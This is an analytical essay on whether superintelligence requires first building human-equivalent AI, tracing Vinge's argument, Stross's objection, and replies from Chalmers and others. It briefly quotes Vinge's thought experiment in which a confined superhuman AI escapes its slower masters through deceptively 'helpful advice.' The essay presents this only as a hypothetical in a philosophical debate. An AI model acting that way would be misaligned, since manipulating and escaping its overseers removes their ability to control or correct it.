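# Whether superintelligence must pass through human-equivalent AI: Vinge's argument, Stross's objection and the replies

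## What the dispute is about

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best people in nearly all mental work. People have long asked whether engineers can build one only by first building a machine that equals people, and two science-fiction writers shaped the current debate. In 1993 Vernor Vinge argued that once somebody builds a machine equal to a human mind, machines that surpass it will soon follow. In 2011 Charles Stross replied that superintelligence is unlikely because it requires first building a human-equivalent machine, which is itself unlikely.

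Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist. He made his case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over driving progress. He won Hugo Awards for three novels and two novellas and died in March 2024, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

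Stross is a British novelist who studied pharmacy and then computer science. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) depicts a Singularity, and some readers assumed he believed in one. He answered them in a blog post, *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011). Only the first of the three arguments concerns superintelligent machines. He corrected the same assumption again in *dude you broke the future* (2018).

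Vinge claims that human-equivalent AI is enough for superintelligence to follow, and Stross claims that superintelligence cannot come without it. These claims are logically compatible, and someone who accepted both would only have to decide how likely human-equivalent AI is. But many of Stross's critics disputed his claim that human-equivalent AI is necessary, referred to here as the necessity premise.

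A little probability shows how much hangs on it. Let H be the event that somebody builds a human-equivalent machine first, and S the arrival of superintelligence. Then

P(S) = P(H) × P(S | H) + P(not H) × P(S | not H).

Vinge claims that P(S | H), the probability of superintelligence given human-equivalent AI, is high. Stross's doubt is about P(H), the probability of human-equivalent AI itself. The necessity premise sets P(S | not H) to zero, so the probability of superintelligence is just P(H) × P(S | H). In an invented example, a reader who puts P(H) at 10% and P(S | H) at 90% gets 9% for superintelligence if the premise holds. If the premise fails and the reader puts P(S | not H) at 30%, the total is 36%. P(H) is still 10%, but three quarters of the total now comes from superintelligence arriving without human-equivalent AI, which the premise had ruled out.

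### Equal to people, or like people

A *human-equivalent* machine matches people across the whole range of mental work, however it works inside. A *human-like* machine thinks in the way people do, with similar mechanisms, drives or development. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They call an intelligence "outwardly familiar" if it acts as people do in tasks that need intelligence, and "inwardly familiar" if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms.

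Either property can occur without the other. A program that did every office job as well as the staff, but by methods no brain uses, would be human-equivalent without being human-like. A faithful simulation of a newborn's brain would be very human-like but would match no adult at anything. In the discussion under Stross's post, one contributor expected a human-equivalent program to spend its first months trying to eat its own left foot, as a baby does. That is a fair guess about a copy of a human mind, but it doesn't follow for a machine that only matches human abilities.

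The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described it as an intellect that far outdoes even the ablest people "in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is therefore superhuman at chess but far from a superintelligence. Vinge quotes an older, stricter definition from the statistician I. J. Good, whose "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 far surpasses *all* the intellectual activities of any person.

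The difference between "all" and "practically every" matters here. Good's machine is better than people at everything, so it must have reached human level in everything. Bostrom's definition allows exceptions. A machine that outdid every scientist, lawyer and diplomat but was very bad at judging which of two jokes is funnier could count as superintelligent without ever having been human-equivalent.

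### "At least" and "exactly"

"Human-level" is ambiguous in another way, since it can mean at least as good as people, or about as good as people and no better. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers uses the first meaning. He defines "AI" as artificial intelligence of human level or greater, "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Under these definitions, every AI++ is also an AI, and the first AI ever built could already be an AI+ when it is switched on.

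On the "at least" reading, the necessity premise is almost trivially true. If nobody ever builds a machine at least as good as people, then nobody builds a superintelligence, apart from the odd exception that Bostrom's wording permits. But it is then harder to argue that such machines are unlikely, because the argument has to rule out the whole class, including machines that jump from clearly worse than people to clearly better and machines that don't resemble people at all.

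On the "exactly" reading, the necessity premise becomes the one that needs a defence, because it is far from obvious why a machine would have to stop close to human performance on its way up. It is easy to believe that no machine will ever be close to human performance in every kind of mental work at once, since that would be quite a coincidence.

An argument that uses the first sense in one premise and the second in the other equivocates. Stross's argument risks this because his reasons for thinking human-equivalent AI unlikely, which concern the evolved body and the human traits that no customer would pay for, count mainly against a machine that is human-*like*. Much of the disagreement between Stross and his critics is about whether those reasons also count against machines that are not human-like.

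### One scale or many abilities

Superintelligence must pass through human level in a trivial sense. If intelligence were a single quantity, like height, anything that grew from below the human mark to above it would cross that mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to a climb, in which whoever reaches the summit has passed the three-quarter mark, though not necessarily by the path other hikers took. This assumes a smooth ascent, but developers release machines in steps. On a scale where people score 100, a model that scores 70 may have a successor that scores 130. No machine would then have scored 100, unless one counts half-trained versions in the laboratory.

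More important, we cannot infer what a machine can do from the fact that it has crossed human level. Suppose people score 100 for arithmetic and 100 for conversation, and a machine scores 180 and 20. Its average is 100, so it is at human level. But its score falls to 60 if arithmetic counts for a quarter of the total, and rises to 140 if arithmetic counts for three quarters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no choice of weights is the right one, because there are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to rank them, so they reject the single scale. On their view, the mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. The writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar complaint at The Technium, where he compares the usual picture of intelligence to a sound getting louder in decibels.

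The machine then improves, first to 300 and 90, then to 400 and 150. It ends far above people in one ability and well above them in the other, and at no stage were both scores near 100. The same holds for any number of abilities. Each must pass human level on the way up, but they need not do so at the same time. The machine becomes at least human-level in everything when its last ability reaches that level, and by then the others may be far above it.

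The substantial version of the necessity premise is that a machine with roughly the human range of abilities, at roughly human strength, must exist before a superintelligence can. This is true only if something links those abilities.

A machine can surpass people at one task without first matching them at everything. Pocket calculators have outdone nearly everyone at long division since they first went on sale, and no earlier model could also hold a conversation, plan a dinner and divide about as well as a clerk. This example doesn't show whether broad ability is as easy to achieve as one narrow skill. A defender of the premise that superintelligence must pass through human-equivalent AI can say that long division is easy to isolate, while running a company or a laboratory draws on many abilities at once, and that perhaps the only way to get them all is roughly the human way. That position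 is reasonable, but it needs its own argument.

The best support for the claim that superintelligence must pass through human-equivalent AI would be evidence that abilities rise together. In people they do, to some extent. Many intelligence researchers accept a general factor, *g*, that correlates with many different mental capacities. If machines were built the same way, their abilities would improve together and would all have to reach roughly human level at about the same time. But Chalmers points out that correlations within our species need not carry over to artificial systems. For example, language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that no sensible person infers from this the broad competence that the same score might suggest in a human.

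The philosopher Susan Schneider goes further and argues that AI will probably never match human abilities exactly. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she uses "strict AGI" (from "artificial general intelligence") for a system whose cognitive abilities match those of a normal human in function or behaviour. She calls large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, "savant systems" because they already exceed people in some respects and trail them in others. To turn one into a strict AGI, its makers would have to repair its weaknesses and also "dumb down" strengths such as writing ten pages in seconds, and she sees no reason why they would do that merely to satisfy a definition. This argument seems to me strong enough to shift the burden of proof to those who expect exact parity.

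It does not show that the weak abilities will ever catch up. Schneider herself accepts that machines may remain deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not rely on a single scale of intelligence. The argument that machine intelligence will keep increasing itself requires only one capacity, such as programming ability, that helps to produce more of itself, and a link from that capacity to others that people care about. The relevant human level is then human programming ability, which a machine could pass while still being very poor at conversation.

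### Intelligence and consciousness

Both writers mix intelligence with other traits. Vinge writes of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, and of networks that may "wake up". Stross asks whether anyone wants machines that are "conscious and volitional". Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Consciousness is having experiences, such as pain or the look of red. Volition, in Stross's sense of having motives of one's own, is distinct from both.

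The definition of superintelligence concerns only what a system can do. Bostrom explicitly leaves open whether a superintelligence has experiences. Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour for the purposes of his argument, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

Stross asks whether shutting down a conscious program would be murder, and he thinks society may restrict research that could produce one. Such restrictions would make conscious machines less likely, but they would make superintelligence less likely only if highly intelligent machines would be conscious, or if the restrictions also covered unconscious machines. A commenter on his post raised the traditional view that intelligence requires consciousness, so that a machine must be conscious to understand language, take hints, drive a car or play chess. Machines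 now play chess, drive cars and act on hints in ordinary language. Whether any of them is conscious remains disputed, but their makers did not have to settle that question to build them.

### Why the answer matters for risk

If the substantial version of the necessity premise is true, any reason to doubt that human-equivalent AI will be built is also a reason to doubt that superintelligence will be, which can reassure people who fear superintelligence. If that version is false, superintelligence could arrive even if nobody ever builds a machine with the human range of abilities. There would still have to be a workable route to it, and rejecting the premise does not supply one.

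The premise also affects what warning signs people look for. On what Schneider calls the "Standard View", AGI comes first, superintelligence follows rapidly as the machine improves itself, and humanity may have only one chance to control it. Schneider shares the fear about control, but she thinks that treating strict AGI as a precondition could lead people to miss what is already in front of them, because a savant system might become superintelligent without ever resembling a person.

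Someone who waits for human-equivalent AI is likely to misjudge how capable machines are in the meantime. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an error no human would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, does not prove that a machine is far less intelligent than people. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a mind immune to them, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

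## Vinge's argument from human equivalence to superhuman intelligence

Vinge opened his 1993 essay by forecasting that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

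He gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one would be enough. But the number matters less if the routes are likely to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Vinge said, however, that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In 2003 notes for a reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (2013), he added that the fourth also depends on it indirectly. If there is a 70% chance that hardware keeps improving, and each route has its 30% chance only if it does, the total falls to 53%.

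### Sufficient, but not necessary

Human equivalence appears only under the first route. Vinge wrote that most of the controversy about AI is about whether people can create human equivalence in a machine, and that if they can, "there is little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterward. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, included in Elon University's record of predictions, he called it "only a small leap" to imagine people then making machines smarter than any human, or causing them to be made.

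This conditional makes human equivalence sufficient for superhuman intelligence, but not necessary. The other three routes don't require a human-equivalent machine, so Stross's later doubts about such machines apply to only one of the four.

Even on the first route, Vinge allowed that a machine might go from inert to superhuman in one step, without a human-equivalent stage. He thought the decisive event might surprise the researchers, and imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and they had only been tweaking some parameters.

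One passage does come close to the necessity premise. Vinge wrote that improving on the minds people already have should be less work than "figuring out first what we really are" and then reproducing it all in a machine. Here he pictured pure AI research as an attempt to reproduce the whole human mind. But he was arguing that people would probably reach superhuman intelligence by improving human minds instead.

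Vinge called the other route *intelligence amplification*, meaning the use of computers, networks and interfaces to raise human ability. He thought it was "very likely" a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI, because it starts from the human brain, where the hardest development problems are already solved. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and designing displays that let people use their intuition to guide a computer's search for good solutions. Vinge thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

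A defender of the necessity premise can correctly reply that a clever person with a workstation is not a superintelligent *machine*, but such people might go on to build one. Chalmers counts brains with nonbiological parts as artificial, and he suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion. The core would limit speed and perhaps ability, so somebody would eventually replace it or design entirely new systems. Superintelligent machines could then arrive without anyone first building a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person.

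### The hardware trend and the date

Vinge based his forecast mainly on computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had for three decades been promising results within thirty years. So Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

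Vinge assumed that self-aware machines would need hardware at least as powerful as the brain. He expected them only once hardware had become substantially more powerful than that, because writing the software would probably involve many false starts. This supports his inference from human equivalence to superhuman intelligence. If computers are already a hundred times as powerful as a human-equivalent program needs, and the program can use the extra power, it could think a hundred times as fast as a person from the start.

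Nobody knew how far computer hardware was from matching the human brain. At an August 1992 workshop run by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

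If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66, so the larger gap alone would only delay parity until about 2058. But Vinge doubted that the trend could last that long without help from machines, because each generation of hardware is more complex to design than the last. If people could not automate that work, he expected progress to level off in the early 2000s. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up", and "we might never see a Singularity".

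He granted that the outcome would be the same if either the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose, both well-known critics of AI, was right. Searle argues that a machine could behave exactly as a person does and still lack a mind. Penrose argues that no computation can reproduce human thought.

Vinge conceded too much to Searle, because superintelligence depends on what a machine can do, not on whether it has a mind. Penrose's argument is more threatening because it concerns what machines can do. But Chalmers points out that Penrose attributes the brain's special powers to natural quantum processes, which engineers might learn to use in an artificial system.

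### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two things that "more intelligent" could mean in the conditional, while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" over some years of your own time that would incidentally set you free. Each of those years would last about half a minute for your masters.

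Vinge used *weak superhumanity* for a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, and *strong superhumanity* for a mind that is better in kind. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, so he offered a comparison. He doubted that a dog's mind running on an extremely fast computer would gain the insight of a person, even after "a thousand years of doggy living". At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take about nine hours.

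The dog example complicates Vinge's own conditional. Faster hardware would easily make a human-equivalent machine weakly superhuman. But if speed can't give a dog a human mind, it isn't obvious that it can make a human-equivalent machine strongly superhuman, and Vinge thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to life after the Singularity.

Vinge hinted at a solution when he added that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed might be a different matter. Dogs can't rewire themselves, but people study minds and write programs, so a fast human-equivalent machine could spend its thousand years trying to design a better mind. In its strong sense, the conditional depends on whether the machine would succeed.

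Weak superhumanity may be enough for most practical purposes. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1965, before Vinge's essay, I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of those activities. He said the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Vinge quotes the passage and credits Good with capturing the essence of the runaway. Good also thought that somebody would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

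Good's argument starts with a more capable machine than Vinge's does. By definition, Good's ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who built it, so it can build something they could not. A machine that only equals its builders lacks this advantage. Building it shows that designers of their ability can produce an equally able machine, but doesn't by itself show that such designers can produce a better one.

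Good's argument takes the first ultraintelligent machine as given, so a human-equivalent machine would have to become superhuman before the argument applied to it. Greater speed, many copies working together, or further work by the same engineers could make it superhuman. The argument does not require a human-equivalent machine to come first.

### The halving series

Other writers used speed to fill the gap. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the future of AI, gave a short version in 1996 that Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once human-equivalent machines do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and the next in three. The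 total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings, the elapsed time is 4 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years. The tenth doubling, which makes the machines about a thousand times as fast as at the start, comes a day and a half before the end of the four years, and the twentieth comes two minutes before the end. In theory, speed passes every finite limit by the end of year four.

As Chalmers says, physics rules out the infinite ending, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limits. The early terms would shrink like this only if two conditions hold.

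First, each doubling must take about the same amount of thinking as the last. If each takes *r* times as much as the one before, the total becomes 4/(2 − *r*) years, as long as *r* is below 2. With *r* at 1.5, the total is eight years instead of four. With *r* at 2, every doubling takes two years, so speed keeps growing at the steady rate computer makers had already achieved instead of exploding.

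Second, no part of the work can depend on outside processes that take a fixed amount of time. Suppose that building each new generation of chips takes six months in a factory, however fast the designers think. Ten doublings then take about nine years, and after that the speed doubles roughly every six months. Growth would still be extraordinary, but the doubling times would no longer add up to a finite total. Factories, experiments and deliveries don't speed up just because the designers do, so this condition seems less likely to hold than the first.

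The acceleration in this argument starts at human equivalence because human designers don't get faster when their computers do. But the calculation relies on only one human ability, designing computers, so a machine that could do nothing else would start the same acceleration. The series also leads only to weak superhumanity, unless each generation is qualitatively better as well as faster. Yudkowsky, who had predicted a singularity by 2021, later marked his page obsolete and no longer endorses the date or the argument from hardware trends.

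### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010) gave the argument its most careful form, using his terms AI, AI+ and AI++ for machine intelligence of human level or greater, beyond the most intelligent human, and far beyond that:

1. Barring defeaters, somebody will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
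4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed.

The second premise is close to Vinge's conditional, and the third is Good's intelligence explosion. "AI" here means human level *or greater*, so a machine that surpassed human level without first equalling it would also satisfy the first premise. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the substantial version of the necessity premise.

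Vinge had "little doubt" that superhuman intelligence would follow human equivalence, and Chalmers gives a reason to expect it. He argues that engineers will get from AI to AI+ if they produced the AI by an *extendible* method, meaning one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate simulation only copies the same person more faithfully. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are better candidates, since people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm and run it for longer.

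Vinge's argument is weakest if the first human-equivalent machine is a copied brain, because its makers may have no idea how to make it more intelligent. Chalmers replies that copied brains could run on faster hardware, or in large groups, and help find a method of building AI that can be improved beyond the human level. That is plausible, but the step from human-equivalent to superhuman intelligence would then require research, and nobody can know in advance how long it would take.

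The third premise needs a longer argument. The first AI+ (AI₁) is more intelligent than its creator (AI₀) by some amount δ. If each machine can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, enough generations will lead to AI++. The crucial assumption is Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

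It could fail through diminishing returns. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains compound to about 21%, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit, and that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers answered in 2012 that his definition of δ already excludes shrinking steps, and that getting from AI to AI+ takes only a small extension. Both answers are right, but McDermott can still deny that machines will keep managing steps of that size. Chalmers says that he has no knockdown argument against this, and that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, which none of the commentators on his 2010 article had focused on.

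He also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains have limits. Machine design may differ in both respects, but someone has to show that it does.

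### Bringsjord's objection

Selmer Bringsjord, another commentator, thought the theory of computation shows that the argument is fatally flawed. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer. No Turing machine can solve certain exactly defined problems, such as deciding for any given program whether it will ever stop. Mathematicians can describe hypothetical "super-Turing" machines that would solve them. As Chalmers reports the objection, a machine of the ordinary class can never create one of the higher class, so a chain of designs that starts from ordinary AI can never reach AI++. Bringsjord added that people belong to the higher class, which would put even human-level AI out of reach.

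Chalmers made four replies:

- Intelligence is not the same thing as computational class. If people are ordinary computing systems, then mice, apes, average people and Einstein all belong to one class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of it.
- The theorem limits only what a machine can create from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can imitate, a machine that could manipulate physical objects might assemble a super-Turing device out of them.
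- There is little reason to believe that people are in the higher class.
- If people are in the higher class, natural processes put them there, and engineers might build machines that use the same processes.

The first reply seems decisive. A chess program that loses to children and one that beats the world champion are both ordinary computer programs, and the theorem doesn't prevent going from one to the other. Bringsjord would need to show that superintelligence requires solving problems that no computer can solve, which is not part of the usual definitions.

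### The forecast after 1993

In 2003, Vinge still thought the range from 2005 to 2030 was reasonable. But he now believed his essay had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that people might have all the hardware they needed and never learn to organise it into something superhuman. He proposed a half-serious law that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, software then improves by only a fixed amount every two years. Chalmers also thought in 2010 that software was the main bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide to dates.

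In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described the symptoms of such a failure. Writing software would remain a job for software engineers. Large automation projects would fail ever more spectacularly. Customers would lose interest in faster chips because nobody could use them properly, and manufacturers would slow down even without reaching a physical limit. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity was. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

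In October 2008 Vinge told the CNBC reporter Bob Pisani that he was keeping to 2030, "barring major human disasters", according to the blog post *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008). He also said that classic trendline analysis was "seriously doomed", although his own date came largely from a trendline. In an essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's latest ideas about the singularity*, he argued that the change might take only hours. He pointed to how fast malicious software spreads, and to how much faster early humans changed the world than other animals could.

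By the time he spoke to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) had added another path, in which networked sensors and processors embedded in everyday objects become intelligent together. He kept the same dates and again gave the range of projects that might lead to the Singularity as one of the strongest arguments for it.

As of December 2026, nobody has built a superintelligence, and the forecast has four years left. But the symptoms Vinge listed in 2007 don't describe the present, since AI programs write a large share of new software and companies are buying advanced chips as fast as manufacturers can make them. The failure he feared most has not happened, and 2030 looks much less eccentric than it did in 1993, though it could still easily be wrong.

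A missed date would not refute the conditional. If human-equivalent AI arrived in 2045 and superintelligence followed two years later, Vinge would still have been right that the first leads to the second. If a machine that had never been human-equivalent became superintelligent in 2029, his forecast would be correct, but the conditional would remain untested.

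## Stross's objection and the replies of June 2011

Stross doubted that anybody would build a human-equivalent machine. He did not dispute Vinge's conditional, and he admitted that he could not prove that such a machine would not rapidly raise itself to "de-facto god-hood".

Stross's post appeared in June 2011, and Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) drew attention to it on 22 June. The first replies came within a day or so.

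### The argument in steps

In *Three arguments against the singularity*, the case against superintelligent machines takes up only a few paragraphs. Its steps are:

1. Engineers who follow Vinge's programme reach superintelligence in increments, by way of human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence emerges from human physiology, and evolution kept it because it helped primates to survive.
3. What helped primates to survive is of little use to a machine, or to people who want work out of it, so developers will leave much of it out.
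4. Ethical objections to conscious machines, and laws that follow from them, may stand in the way.
5. So human-equivalent AI is unlikely.
6. So superintelligent AI is unlikely.

Steps 2 to 4 give separate reasons for step 5. If human intelligence depends on a human body, it may be too hard to reproduce in a machine. If customers don't want all of it, nobody will pay for the attempt. And if conscious software might have rights, governments may restrict the experiments, as they already restrict destructive research on human embryos. If, for illustration, there were an even chance of overcoming each obstacle, and the three were independent, the chance of overcoming them all would be one in eight. Vinge had instead argued from several routes to superintelligence, any one of which would be enough.

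Step 3 gives good reason to doubt that anyone will build a human-*like* machine, but little reason to doubt a human-equivalent one, unless broad ability turns out to require motives of one's own. The traits that Stross expects developers to leave out are sleeping for about 30% of the time, laziness, emotional instability and having motives of one's own. A machine that needed no sleep and was emotionally stable could still do everything a person does at work, and would get more done. Language, planning and learning also persisted because they helped primates to survive, and customers want those abilities. Stross himself expects people to want computers that understand their language and can take hints.

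Stross expected "increasingly solicitous machines", with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He described a design suggested by the novelist Karl Schroeder, which Stross had used in his own novel *Rule 34*. An AI might project its sense of identity onto its user, as some people with brain damage project theirs onto an outside object, and so perceive the user's needs as its own. Stross thought such a machine would be extremely unlikely to try to raise its own intelligence.

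Stross offered only guesses about likelihood because, he said, proving his case would require showing that a highly complex activity was impossible when nobody had really attempted it. He concluded that it was unwise to live on the assumption that any of this would arrive within his lifetime. A forecast of that kind can still be sound despite a small gap in its logic, but the gap between steps 5 and 6 is too large.

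### Why step 6 needs the necessity premise

Vinge claimed that if somebody builds a human-equivalent machine, superintelligence will follow. His claim doesn't rule out reaching superintelligence without such a machine. To get from "human-equivalent AI is unlikely" to "superintelligent AI is unlikely", Stross needs the premise that superintelligent AI can't be built without first building human-equivalent AI.

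Stross wrote that those who pursue "Vernor's program" get to superintelligence by way of human-equivalent AI, which is a claim about one programme and not quite a claim that every route must pass through that stage. It also misdescribes the programme, since Vinge gave four routes and allowed that a machine might jump straight from inert to superhuman. But Stross drew the general conclusion, ruling out a fast take-off, a slow one and "any kind of AI-mediated exponential outburst". Knapp (2011), in *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?*, also took him to mean that human-level AI is a necessary step.

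In the example given earlier, human-equivalent AI has a 10% chance, and superintelligence has a 90% chance if it comes and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The table keeps the last two figures and varies the first:

| Chance of human-equivalent AI | Chance of superintelligence if the stage is necessary | Chance of superintelligence if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| 10% | 9% | 36% |
| 20% | 18% | 42% |
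| 50% | 45% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 84% |

The last column covers the case where the necessity premise fails. It follows the formula 0.30 + 0.60 × P(H), where P(H) is the chance of human-equivalent AI, so it never falls below 30%. If the premise holds, lowering P(H) from 10% to 1% cuts the chance of superintelligence by nine tenths. If the premise fails, the same change lowers it by less than six percentage points. Stross argued almost entirely for a lower P(H), which matters far more if the premise holds.

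The physicist Michael Nielsen had also left out the other routes in January 2011, when he estimated the chance of a Singularity by multiplying probabilities along a chain that starts with human-level AI. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, he thought that a reasonable person could put the probability of the first link anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. He could imagine a sceptic choosing 0.2, but found 0.01 hard to take seriously, because such confidence would require an insight into human thought that nobody yet has. His chain has no term for superintelligence that arrives some other way. This doesn't matter if "human-level" means human level or above, since the first link then covers every superintelligence. If it means a machine roughly equal to people, the omitted probability could be as large as the 27 points in the example.

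Stross could concede that human-equivalent AI is not strictly necessary for superintelligence and still keep his conclusion. If superintelligence had only a 5% chance without a human-equivalent stage, its total probability would be 13.5%, which most people would call unlikely. With P(H) at 10%, the total stays under one half as long as the other routes have less than about a 45% chance. So he needs only to show that the other routes are improbable, but his post contains no argument about them.

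### The reader who asked about the human template

One reader commented that Stross had considered whether self-improving AI is possible "based on a human template", but not whether it is possible in general. The reader also had doubts about the general case, because raising a machine's intelligence rapidly, without breaking it and without a model to work from, sounded incredibly difficult and perhaps impossible.

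Stross quoted the doubt and answered "Yup". He described the task as "assembling an AI by mimicking an existing model", and said evolution might have fitted that model so closely to its job as the operating system of "a shaved plains ape" that it would be hard to alter.

In this answer, Stross accepts the reader's doubt but doesn't address the complaint. The reader was worried that we have no model, and Stross replied that the model we have is hard to alter. His reply also suggests why the necessity premise seemed to him too obvious to defend. If building AI means imitating the brain, the imitation naturally comes before any improvement on it. The premise is then nearly true by definition, but only for AI built that way.

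Around the same time, an interviewer asked Stross by email what would convince him that human-level machines were within five years' reach. He named a good functional simulation of a human neuron and a working model of how the brain and peripheral nervous system operate. He also said he would start stocking up on canned goods and ammunition if somebody showed him a household robot that could clean the toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans. The neuron simulation is a milestone for people who want to copy the brain, but a machine could pass the household test however it worked inside, so Stross also had a way to recognise progress that didn't depend on copying humans.

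He supported his view of the brain with a comparison from genetics. To understand why cells activate different regions of a chromosome, biologists have to know how the DNA folds inside the nucleus as well as its sequence, and he suspected that the brain's wiring held similar "gotchas". Another reader objected that brains must be easy to alter, since natural selection had altered those of primates in many ways over fifteen million years. Altering one *intelligently* seemed nearly impossible to this reader, because a brain is a mass of feedback loops that nobody can follow. But engineers can also search without understanding, using artificial evolution or machine learning to find designs they could not have worked out beforehand. The reader's point is therefore more useful to Stross's opponents than to Stross.

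A reader also suggested that uploaded people could think much faster than ordinary ones if computers kept improving. Stross replied that chip makers were close to a limit, with features already down to about 20 nanometres. Stacking circuits in layers would make them hard to cool and raise costs at least in proportion to the number of layers. Somebody answered that computers can also gain power by using many processors side by side, and AI developers have since gained much of their extra computing power this way.

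### Anissimov and Knapp

Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had argued with Stross before. In a 2009 reply quoted in Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross*, he called the Singularity very likely for any intelligent species that survives long enough to enhance its own intelligence. He argued that people can engineer intelligence and that early forms of the technologies for doing so already existed.

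His first post of June 2011 treated Stross as saying that human-level AI is impossible. Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* quotes him as finding this a novel argument, since almost nobody but religious thinkers believed it. In 2008 he had searched the academic literature for arguments against human-level AI and found little beyond *What Computers Can't Do*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and a volume of replies to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. But Stross had written "unlikely" and said he couldn't prove impossibility. The shortage of published arguments doesn't show much either, because few academics write papers against a machine that nobody is close to building.

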